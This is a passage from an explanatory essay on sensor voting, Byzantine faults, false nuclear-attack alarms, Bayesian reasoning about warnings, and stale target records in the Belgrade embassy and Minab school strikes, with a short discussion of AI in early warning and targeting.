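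This common-cause failure made the voting logic reject the good sensor. Suppose the two frozen vanes read 4 degrees while the true angle rises to 18. The readings are 4, 4 and 18, so the median and a majority vote both give 4. The frozen vanes even look more convincing than two working ones because they match exactly, while the readings of working vanes always differ slightly.

The two matching sensors overrode the third in the aircraft's angle-of-attack protection, but the third alone was enough to trigger the stall warning. The A320's computers normally limit how far the pilots can raise the angle of attack, and the crew wanted to demonstrate this protection by letting the aircraft slow down. According to David and Sartorius, the two blocked sensors inhibited the protection and caused the cockpit display to show false values for the speeds at which it should act. The stall warning still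 sounded close to the angle at which the wing should theoretically stall, which showed that the third sensor was working and that its value reached the warning system.

That difference makes sense. A warning that responds to the highest of the three readings would have gone off at 18 degrees in the example above. But any one vane that fails high can also set it off, which is tolerable for a warning but dangerous for a system that moves the controls.

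When two of three sensors agree on a wrong value, the system can report the correct one as faulty. In 2014, two vanes froze on an Airbus A321, and the aircraft's fault-reporting system listed a failure of the third. The crew switched off the unit connected to the third vane, saw no change, and switched it back on. Technicians on the ground then compared the three values and suggested that the other two vanes might be frozen.

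At Perpignan, the crew improvised the demonstration at about 4,000 feet and waited, somewhat passively, for a protection that could not act. They were relying on the aircraft's reaction to judge when they had reached the limit, so the lack of one seemed to mean they had not reached it yet. When the stall warning sounded, the captain at first responded correctly by adding thrust and lowering the nose. What happened next had more to do with the computers' change to a simpler mode, which is discussed again below.

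### The filter that let spikes through on Qantas 72

An error was easier to outvote on Qantas flight 72 than at Perpignan, because only one source was wrong. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the accident to one of three air data inertial reference units, which process sensor data and pass them to other systems. That unit began to send out spikes in the data for every quantity it measured. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* records that most of the injured passengers were sitting with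 their seatbelts unfastened.

The computers had a filter against such spikes. FlightGlobal describes how it worked. The computer compared the angles of attack from all three units, and if one deviated significantly, it memorised the most recent valid value and used that for 1.2 seconds. A single short spike would be over by then. If the unit produced another spike exactly as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the filter failed. A simplified timeline with invented angles shows the gap:

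| Time since first spike | Faulty unit sends | Computer uses |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2° | 2° |
| 0 s | 50° | 2° (held) |
| 0.5 s | 2° | 2° (held) |
| 1.2 s | 50° | 50° |

The last value matched that of an aircraft about to stall, so the computer lowered the nose. The filter treated the fault as over once the holding period ended, without checking whether the new value was any better than the one it had just rejected.

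ATSB found in an interim report that the other two units kept working correctly. A plain median of the three readings would therefore have ignored every spike, whatever their spacing. The aircraft had enough good data to avoid the accident, and the weakness was in how the software combined it. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it, according to ATSB (2011).

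Testing would have had little chance of finding the flaw. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, according to the investigation report cited by Australian Aviation. Two other flights had similar faults in the same kind of unit, but neither pitched down suddenly. Airbus could have found the problem by analysing how the filter would respond to a second spike at each possible moment, but its safety assessment in the early 1990s did not fully consider repeated spikes. The investigators never established what triggered the spikes.

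### Units that send different values to different receivers

The argument for the median assumed that every computer gets the same three readings, but a faulty unit can give different computers different readings. For example, a worn transmitter may put out a voltage halfway between a 0 and a 1, which one computer reads as 0 and another as 1. Two working computers can then apply the same rule correctly and still reach different answers.

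*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) analyses this kind of fault through a story about an army. Several generals surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, but some are traitors who may send different messages to different colleagues. The paper proves that with ordinary messages the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal, so tolerating *m* traitors requires at least 3*m* + 1 generals. One traitor requires four generals, and two require seven. If everyone sees the same readings, a median needs only three readings to tolerate one faulty one, and five to tolerate two.

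The case of three units shows where the extra one comes from. Let one be a sensor unit and the other two be computers that both need its reading. Each computer receives the value directly, then asks the other what it received. Any solution has to meet two conditions:

1. All working computers use the same value.
2. If the sensor unit works, all working computers use the value it sent.

Now suppose that one of the three is faulty, and nobody knows which. Imperial College London, in teaching notes on the problem, compares two situations that look identical to one of the receivers. A third completes the argument:

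| Case | Faulty unit | What computer 1 has | What computer 2 has |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computer 2 | 5 from the sensor, 25 from computer 2 | (faulty) |
| B | Sensor unit | 5 from the sensor, 25 from computer 2 | 25 from the sensor, 5 from computer 1 |
| C | Computer 1 | (faulty) | 25 from the sensor, 5 from computer 1 |

In case A the sensor sent 5 to both computers, and computer 2 falsely passed it on as 25. Condition 2 requires computer 1 to use 5. In case C the sensor sent 25 to both, and condition 2 requires computer 2 to use 25. In case B the sensor sent 5 to computer 1 and 25 to computer 2, and both computers passed on their values correctly. Computer 1 has the same information as in case A, so it must use 5, and computer 2 has the same information as in case C, so it must use 25. The two working computers now use different values, which breaks condition 1. No program can avoid this,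 because a program can only respond to the information it has.

A third computer solves the problem. Suppose the faulty sensor unit sends 5, 12 and 25 to the three computers. Each passes on what it received, so all three have the same set of numbers and take the same median, 12. That value may be wrong, but the computers agree on it, and condition 2 does not apply because the sensor is faulty. If instead one computer is faulty and a working sensor sends 5 to all three, each working computer has 5 from the sensor, 5 from the other working computer and an arbitrary third number from the faulty one. The median is 5 whatever the third number is.

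The general bound follows from the three-unit case. Suppose some method let 3*m* units tolerate *m* faulty ones. Three units could then use it by each simulating *m* units. A fault in one of the three would corrupt only the *m* units it simulates, which the method could tolerate, so three units could tolerate one fault, which the cases above rule out.

Agreeing on a sensor reading is no easier when two computers only need to settle on nearly the same angle. *The Generals*, an explanation of the paper, shows this with generals who only need to attack within ten minutes of one another. More than two-thirds of them must still be loyal, because a method for approximate agreement among three could be turned into a method for exact agreement by using times far enough apart to stand for "attack" and "retreat".

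Lamport and colleagues prove that if every message carries a signature that nobody else can forge, the limit disappears and the loyal generals can agree whatever the number of traitors. In case A, computer 2 could not produce a signed reading of 25 that the sensor had never sent. In case B, the computers would exchange two different signed readings, detect that the sensor unit was faulty and both use the same prearranged default.

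A signature shows only where a value came from. If the frozen sensors at Perpignan had signed every reading they sent, the readings would still have been wrong. The bound of 3*m* + 1 holds whatever the reason a unit misbehaves, so it covers an attacker who chooses the false values as well as a broken part. In both cases it guarantees that the working units agree with each other, but whether they agree on the true value depends on the sensors.

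### Corrupted data in the A320's own computer

A computer can also corrupt a value after every sensor has reported correctly. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive that reproduces the US investigators' text, the aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

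The autopilot stayed on and corrected the aircraft's path after four or five seconds. JetBlue's engineers traced the fault to one of the two elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs, which turn commands into movements of the control surfaces. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* reports the American investigators' early view that the pitch-down likely occurred during a switchover between ELACs. The aircraft had a spare computer, but it may have been vulnerable during the change from one computer to the other.

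On 28 November, Airbus (2025) said its analysis of the event had shown that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". A high-energy particle can do this by flipping a bit, a single 0 or 1 in a computer's memory. For example, flipping the fourth bit from the left in 00000101, which represents 5, gives 00010101, or 21. Taking the median of three good sensors gives no protection if the data is corrupted afterward.

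The European regulator EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify every affected ELAC before the aircraft's next flight, but could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where this could be done. The affected computers had software version L104, and the acceptable substitute was L103+. The order covered about 6,000 aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). Most needed only a quick software change, but Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 1,000 older jets would need new hardware. Within days, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

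The Sun probably did not cause the fault on the JetBlue flight of 30 October. SIDC, Belgium's centre for solar data, reports in *Single Event Upset* that no solar proton event was in progress that day, and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible. A strong solar storm, with an estimated peak of around 60 memory errors per hour per gigabyte in aircraft electronics, did not arrive until 11 November. The evidence for radiation of any kind is also indirect. According to SIDC, Airbus ran many scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all of them except radiation. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than a direct trace, which a flipped bit seldom leaves.

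In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, a discussion among safety engineers, one participant suggested that a condition in the newer program might be more sensitive to a bit flipped by radiation than anything in the older one. This was speculation, but it is consistent with the investigators' later statement that Airbus had identified "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor. On that view, a particle triggered the fault but the software determined how much harm one wrong bit could do, which would explain why a radiation fault was treated by changing the software.

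Nobody has published a final cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, still describes a malfunction of the affected ELAC as a "possible contributing factor". It keeps the ban on L104 and allows approved computers other than L103+ as replacements. It also repeats that the action was urgent because an uncommanded elevator movement could, in the worst case, exceed the aircraft's structural limits. As of August 2026, the American investigation was still open.

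### What to do when the sources disagree

Software that detects a disagreement between sensors must still respond to it. If a fuel tank's two gauges differ, the operator can stop the delivery and send someone to look, which causes a delay. An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait for an inspection. Its designers have mostly chosen among three responses: hold the last good value, hand control to the crew, or switch to a simpler mode.

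Holding the last value deliberately creates a stale report. The possible error is the true state's rate of change multiplied by the length of the hold. In the example tank, the level rises four centimetres a minute, so a hold of 1.2 seconds allows an error of less than a millimetre. If an aircraft's angle of attack is changing by three degrees a second, the same hold allows an error of 3.6 degrees. Short holds therefore suit quantities that change slowly and faults that are brief, and the software also needs a rule for what happens when the hold ends. The A330's rule was poor, and the stuck gauge at Buncefield in effect held its last value for two and a half hours with no such rule.

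The crew can use information the software lacks, such as the view outside, and can judge which instrument has failed. But they need time to do this, and they are handed the problem at its worst moment. The closest comparison is between two Lion Air flights with the same faulty vane. The first crew had a third pilot to help and landed safely, while the second crashed. A design that relies on handing the problem to the crew therefore depends on who is in the cockpit and what they have been told. Boeing had counted on 737 MAX pilots as the backup for MCAS without telling them it existed, and because an alert was missing, they were not told the most useful fact, that the two vanes disagreed.

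A simpler mode needs less data, so it can keep working after some of the data have become unreliable. The A320 normally flies in *normal law*, in which computers interpret the pilot's commands, trim the aircraft and apply the protections. In *direct law*, the control surfaces follow the pilot's stick directly, without automatic trim or the protections. When the aircraft switches to direct law, its handling changes suddenly, and the crew start with whatever settings the computers had already made.

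At Perpignan, the automatic trim left the crew with a setting that proved fatal. As the aircraft slowed, the trim had gradually moved the stabiliser to full nose-up, and the stabiliser stayed there when the computers changed from normal to direct law shortly after the stall warning. The added thrust and rising speed then pushed the nose up further than the captain could counter with the stick. He could have turned the trim wheel by hand or kept the thrust low, but he did neither for long enough to make a difference. The nose rose past 50 degrees, and the aircraft climbed about 1,000 feet before falling into the sea. One of the four safety recommendations in the French investigators' final report concerned the consequences of such changes between control laws.

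## When to believe an alarm: false warnings of nuclear attack

Officers watching for a nuclear attack have to decide whether to believe an alarm while it is happening, unlike the A320's designers, who decided in advance what its computers would do when sensors disagreed. In the Cold War the officers had at most about 30 minutes, the flight time of a land-based missile between the Soviet Union and the United States. Between 1979 and 1983, warning systems on both sides falsely reported attacks. The officers on duty disbelieved the reports each time, but some of their reasons would not have applied to a slightly different false alarm.

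The American system used satellites, which detected the infrared light of a burning rocket motor soon after launch, and radars, which detected the missile itself later in its flight. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. When something looked doubtful, the posts conferred. A *missile display conference* involved the duty officers, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, and a *missile attack conference* would have included the President. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

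### A test scenario, a chip and the Sun

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the auditors of Congress, traces the false alarm to data from a test scenario that had entered the live warning computers. NORAD's computers were running test software that simulated an attack, and its output crossed into the regular warning display in a way that nobody could reproduce. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which publishes declassified documents on the alarms, calls the usual story that someone loaded the wrong tape a distortion. Four months later, NORAD's commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the false alarm.

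The scenario looked real to the NORAD staff at first because it was designed to simulate an attack. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, a White House memo, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for President Carter. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed inconsistencies. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working and had detected none. The satellites were also working and showed no launches. The officers judged the attack false in under six minutes.

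Accounts conflict on how the military responded. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says bomber crews boarded their aircraft and missile crews were on the highest alert, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says bombers and missiles were on full alert. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, says the missile crews received only a preliminary warning, which might be compatible with Brown's version. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, but he had a reason to be reassuring. No one disputes that fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post, without the President.

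NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, NORAD got a separate test facility, which cost $16 million.

The second alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, when SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC's duty controller still ordered the bomber crews to start their engines so they could escape if the attack was real. SAC's screen cleared and then showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union. Next, the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) reports that the alert ended after 3 minutes and 12 seconds.

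Hart and Goldwater report three reasons for disbelieving the alarm: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts' screens disagreed with each other. The last two depended on the kind of fault; the false attack in November, for example, had been orderly.

NORAD constantly tested the lines to the other command posts by sending filler messages, which had the same format as a real warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in the device that assembled the messages apparently began to replace some of the zeros with twos, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. Borning and Forden describe the false numbers as random. According to Hart and Goldwater, the wrong digit was always a 2, and only its position and the command post that received it were random.

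The system used none of the standard methods for detecting errors in these messages. In a very simple one, the sender adds up the digits and includes the sum, and the receiver adds them up again. If a message of 000 is sent with the sum 0 and arrives as 200 with the same sum, the receiver can detect the change. This works only if the sender computes the sum before the message reaches the faulty chip. If the chip changes the digits first, the message goes out as 200 with the sum 2 and passes the check. For the same reason, no such check would have helped in November 1979, when the false missiles were in the data before NORAD composed any message.

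NORAD added a stronger check of this type and software that compared each outgoing message with its source data. It also stopped using blank attack warnings as filler and installed a display that let its own staff see what it was sending to the other posts, which they could not do before.

On 6 June NORAD reproduced the error by running the system in the same configuration, and SAC's crews started their engines again. But Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again under test. The chip is still the likely cause, but this is less certain than most retellings suggest. Accounts of the second June alarm differ. GAO lists it as a threat assessment conference, while *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day, records that officers kept it below that level.

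One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. His military assistant, William Odom, told him that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the President when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better. Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., and another National Security Archive page quotes Odom as saying he monitored the conference call on the June night.

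The third alarm came from a new Soviet satellite system, which reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more, shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and tension was high. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites. According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, his orders were to pass the warning to his superiors. He judged it false. The satellites were aimed at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. That night the Sun, the satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the sensor.

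Petrov had learned to expect an all-out attack, and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) adds that he did not fully trust the new system, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar evidence was weak at first, because radar could not have detected the missiles until some minutes after launch. His distrust of the satellites was reasonable, but it would have applied equally to a true warning. The small number of missiles was his best reason to doubt the alarm, but that number came from chance reflections of light. If the reflections had looked like hundreds of missiles, Forden writes, the Soviet Union might have launched its own.

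### How much one warning should count

In October 1960, NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty after a radar in Greenland detected the rising Moon. Such a figure might describe how well the echoes matched those of missiles, but it cannot be the probability of an attack, because that also depends on how likely an attack was before the radar detected anything.

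*Bayes' rule* combines the two. Take the odds of an attack before the warning, and multiply them by how many times more likely the warning is with an attack than without one. The result is the odds after the warning:

odds after = odds before × (chance of a warning if there is an attack / chance of a warning if there is none)

The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose the chance of an attack on any one occasion, called the *prior* or *base rate*, is one in a million. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one in 10,000 occasions without an attack. A warning is then 9,900 times as likely with an attack as without one, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900. After a single warning from this rather good system, the chance of a real attack is still only about 1%.

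Counting cases gives the same answer. In 100 million occasions there would be 100 attacks:

| | Warnings during the 100 attacks | Warnings on the other occasions | Chance that the warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system warns | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent systems both warn | about 98 | about 1 | about 99% |
| Both warn, and a shared cause makes both wrong once in 100,000 | about 98 | about 1,000 | about 9% |

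The shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each system's errors, as with the two level sensors described earlier, so someone testing the systems one at a time could easily miss it.

If the first system warns of an attack and a second, independent system does not, the chance of an attack falls from 1% to about one in 10,000, provided the second has had time to detect something. The officers had roughly this evidence in November 1979 and June 1980. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles has the same structure. If a false alarm is a hundred times more likely than a real attack to show only five missiles, seeing five cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of a hundred. But that factor depends on an assumption about American war plans, and it would have been wrong if those plans had included a small surprise strike on the Soviet leadership.

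The prior probability of an attack matters just as much. If a crisis raises it to one in 1,000, the same single warning means a 91% chance that the attack is real. Borning warned that officers would be less ready to blame the computer during great tension or a conventional war. Bayes' rule would justify this if the higher prior were sound, but the prior is a guess, and one side's precautions can raise the other side's guess. Soviet observers could have seen some of the American preparations in June 1980 and put their own forces on higher alert.

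Records can at least show how common false alarms are. From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 147 missile display conferences, about one every four days, on detections that might have threatened North America. None of these detections turned out to be an attack on the United States. The officers held another 3,703 conferences on routine matters.

### Two physically different sensors

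The United States sought confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor, a principle called *dual phenomenology*. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor, and a radar detects radio waves that bounce off the missile. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor but does not produce a radar echo like a missile's. The Moon can cause a false alarm on radar, but an infrared sensor would not detect the heat of a rocket motor. Voting among identical sensors would give less protection, because the same sunlight can cause a false alarm in all of them.

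The Soviet Union apparently launched satellites into another orbit in response to the 1983 alarm, which gave it a second angle on the missile fields. Glare was then unlikely to affect both views at once, but both still depended on infrared light. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American missile sent to blind their radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. President Boris Yeltsin activated his device for consulting military advisers in a nuclear crisis. Forden argues that Russia's satellites must have shown Yeltsin that no massive attack was under way, though this is an inference from what the satellites could cover.

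Physically different sensors lose much of their value if their data pass through the same software or communications. In 1980, the satellites and the newer radars for submarine missiles sent data directly to the four main command posts. Every other sensor, including the radars that would confirm an attack by land-based missiles, reported only to NORAD, which processed the data and passed on the results. SAC would therefore have received radar confirmation of a land-based missile attack only as a number in a NORAD message, and the faulty chip could just as easily have written a 2 there. A test scenario can be worse than a faulty chip because it can simulate a consistent attack with several kinds of missiles.

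Officers recognized both American alarms as false because they could compare NORAD's messages with data that had not passed through NORAD. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he had to make that comparison first.

GAO testified in 1985 that false events had continued after the repairs, and that NORAD's computers and those of the other commands still processed data differently. Such differences can expose an error, as the conflicting screens did in June 1980, but they could also cause confusion during a real attack. Borning adds that designers of very complex systems cannot be sure that their assumptions about independence are correct. In the worked example, the figure is 99% or 9% depending on whether the independence assumption holds.

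### Acting before the missiles land

Waiting for a second sensor takes time. Under a policy of *launch-on-warning*, a country fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has exploded. The argument for this policy grew stronger as missiles became more accurate. Half of the warheads from an old American Titan II would land within 1,300 metres of the target, and half of those from a Minuteman III within 280 metres. Warheads that accurate threaten missiles in their silos, so a country that waits may lose its missiles, and an enemy who expects it to wait has more reason to strike first. General Ellis of SAC told Congress that the option was useful because the enemy could not rule out its use.

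The main objection to launch-on-warning is that the alarm may be false. In her thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh (1985) modelled the sequence and timing of warnings and decisions. She found accidental war significantly more likely under launch-on-warning than under *launch-under-attack*, which some writers use to mean a policy that requires stronger confirmation.

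Supporters can reply that caution is also risky. A missile from a submarine near the coast arrives much sooner than one from another continent. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false report of such a launch off Oregon, which made Odom "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Waiting for radar confirmation could take up most of that time.

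Both arguments fit into one formula. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, given all the evidence so far. Let *F* be the harm from acting when there is no attack, and *M* the extra harm from waiting when there is one. Acting is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold depends on the action. Starting the bombers' engines does little harm if the alarm is false and may save the aircraft if it is true. If *M* is 1,000 times *F*, the threshold is about 0.1%, so a single warning with a 1% chance of being true is enough to justify it. On these numbers SAC's order in June 1980 was correct, and Hart and Goldwater called it prudent. But *F* was not zero, because about 100 bomber crews started their engines, and defence officials would not rule out to reporters that another false alarm could set off a chain of alerts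 on both sides.

For launching missiles, *F* is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. *M* is what the country loses by retaliating later, mainly its land-based missiles and perhaps its ability to give orders. This is much less than the harm of the enemy's attack, because retaliation doesn't stop missiles already in flight. If *F* is 20 times *M*, the threshold is about 95%. In the example, two independent warnings make an attack 99% likely, which passes the threshold, but two warnings with a shared cause make it only 9% likely. Submarines at sea would survive an attack on the silos, so a country that has them can wait longer. *M* was smaller for the United States than for the Soviet Union, which kept a larger share of its weapons on land.

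The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a way to reduce *F*. If American submarines ever became vulnerable, the United States would respond to a massive attack by launching about 50 unarmed missiles and arming them in flight by coded command, so a mistaken launch would not have to end in nuclear explosions. Garwin calculated that random noise would almost never produce a valid code. Borning accepted the calculation but thought it misleading because it left out many other possible failures. The Soviet Union would see 50 missiles approaching and might retaliate without knowing that they were unarmed. Garwin's plan also relied on several infrared satellites without waiting for radar, so it would have lost the protection of a physically different sensor.

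### AI in the warning system

By 1987 the defence industry wanted software to merge data from many sensors into a single picture, because people could no longer do it fast enough. The usual argument for AI in early warning is similar. A model could sort the data and pick out unusual patterns, leaving officers more of the available time to think. Borning objected that computer systems, including the AI of his day, lacked common sense and typically gave no sign when a situation exceeded their abilities. Current models are far more capable, but the statistical problem remains. If the prior probability of an attack is one in a million, the false-alarm rate must be about one in a million or lower for a warning to be at least 50% likely to be true. Showing that a system meets that standard would take about three million realistic quiet occasions without a false alarm. Its detection rate would have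 to be estimated from simulations, since nobody has sensor data from a real nuclear attack. If every sensor's data passed through one model, that model could also become the shared cause in the last row of the table.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this does not rule out using AI to prepare the warning they would base it on.

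Another proposal would use AI to search for innocent explanations when an alarm sounds and present the best case against launching. In 1983 such a system could have calculated that the Sun, the satellite and the missile fields were in line. In 1979 it could have reported that test software was running on NORAD's computers, and in 1995 it could have found the notice that preceded the Norwegian launch. A duty officer might not think of these explanations in a few minutes. Under the assumptions above, mistaken restraint also does less harm than a mistaken launch.

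A system built to produce arguments for restraint will also produce them during a real attack. By Bayes' rule, an argument should change the officers' minds only to the extent that it is more likely to appear in a false alarm than in a real attack, so they learn nothing from a well-written case that appears every time. An attacker who knew which explanations the system accepted could also time a strike to fit one, for example by announcing a research launch. To be useful, the system would therefore have to give specific facts that an officer could confirm within a minute or so, and get its sensor data by a separate route from the one that produced the alarm.

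## Old records taken as current: the strikes in Belgrade and Minab

A stale record was once true, unlike the American missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, which were false from the moment they appeared. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. US databases still placed the embassy at an address it had left three years earlier. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab. US databases still listed the building as part of a naval base, which it had once been.

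Testing the instruments won't reveal that a record is out of date. The best clue is the record's age. Suppose that one in 200 military sites on a target list passes to civilian use each year (the rate is invented). After *t* years, the share of entries that are still correct would be 0.995 to the power *t*. On a list of 1,000 buildings with ten-year-old entries, about 49 entries, or 5%, would be wrong.

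Reviewing the list again does not reduce that number unless the reviewer looks at something new. Someone who only checks that each entry is complete and describes a military site will pass all 1,000. A wrong entry is as likely to pass this review as a correct one, so by Bayes' rule, passing does not change the odds that an entry is wrong. If a reviewer instead compared each entry with a recent satellite image and noticed nine in ten changes, about five wrong entries would remain.

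### The embassy at its old address

George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the Belgrade bombing to the House intelligence committee in July 1999. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement. The CIA had its street address but no map that showed the building. An officer estimated its position by comparing addresses on one street with those on another, a technique from land navigation. This gives only an approximate location, because house numbers on neighbouring streets may not line up. Tenet said that nobody should use it to aim bombs. The building the officer chose, about 300 metres from the right one, was the Chinese embassy.

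Old data kept reviewers from catching that mistake, though it had little to do with causing it. Reviewers compared proposed targets with databases of embassies and other places to avoid. The databases still listed the Chinese embassy in the old part of the city, where it had been until 1996. American officials had visited the new building, but nobody had entered its location. Several levels of review raised no objection because they all relied on the same entries. One intelligence officer doubted that the target was the arms agency and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists. China's government did not accept that the bombing was a mistake.

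Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, gives the common short account of the Belgrade bombing, that the United States reportedly relied on an outdated map. Tenet's testimony shows a problem that is harder to fix, because even a recently published map could contain old information. One of the maps was made by the US government in 1997 and still showed the Chinese embassy's old location, though the embassy had moved in 1996.

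### From naval base to school

In Minab, the record was correct when someone made it. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore (2026), in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, compared satellite images of the site from different years for CNN. A later investigation by Bloomberg, which ran as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), fills in some of the years between. Together they show how far the site and the record drifted apart:

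| Date | The site | The US record |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and a Revolutionary Guard naval base share one compound | Military |
| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance | Military |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Military |
| 2019 | A school | Military, while an analyst notes the changes in a separate tool |
| December 2025 | Dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing | Military |
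| 28 February 2026 | Pupils and teachers in the building | Military, and the source of the strike coordinates |

The analyst's note never reached the people who chose targets because the tool that held it was not linked to the official targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises earlier reporting on the inquiry, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US senator Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Those reviews may have made the entry look more reliable, but they evidently added no new evidence about the building.

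The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The priorities of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the classification, probably mattered too. Raw Story's *Trump goal that resulted in deadly school attack questioned as priority* quotes a New York Times report that Iran's navy had not been a top concern of the agency, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. When the navy became a main target of the war, planners needed records that few people had had reason to maintain.

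According to The Decoder, the New York Times also reported that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence and painted walls were already there. Anyone who checked the images for changes could have found some, so the label would have been even more out of date than the images.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates from the DIA's information. Its forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, while Just Security reports three.

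Estimates of the death toll range from about 150 to more than 180. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) repeats a figure of at least 175 that Iranian authorities gave to the New York Times. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County lowered an earlier official total from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children, up from an earlier minimum of 152. The lower figures are more convincing because they come from later counts of individual victims by two bodies whose totals nearly agree.

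### Why nobody stopped the strike

Central Command planned its strikes with the *Maven Smart System*, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose and rank targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American regional command was using Maven by March 2026. Staff could now do work on target lists in minutes that had once taken them hours.

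Journalists have reported three explanations for the strike. The best supported is that nobody updated the record. Officials told several news organisations this, and satellite images confirm that the site had changed. But this explains only why the record was wrong, not why so many people acted on it.

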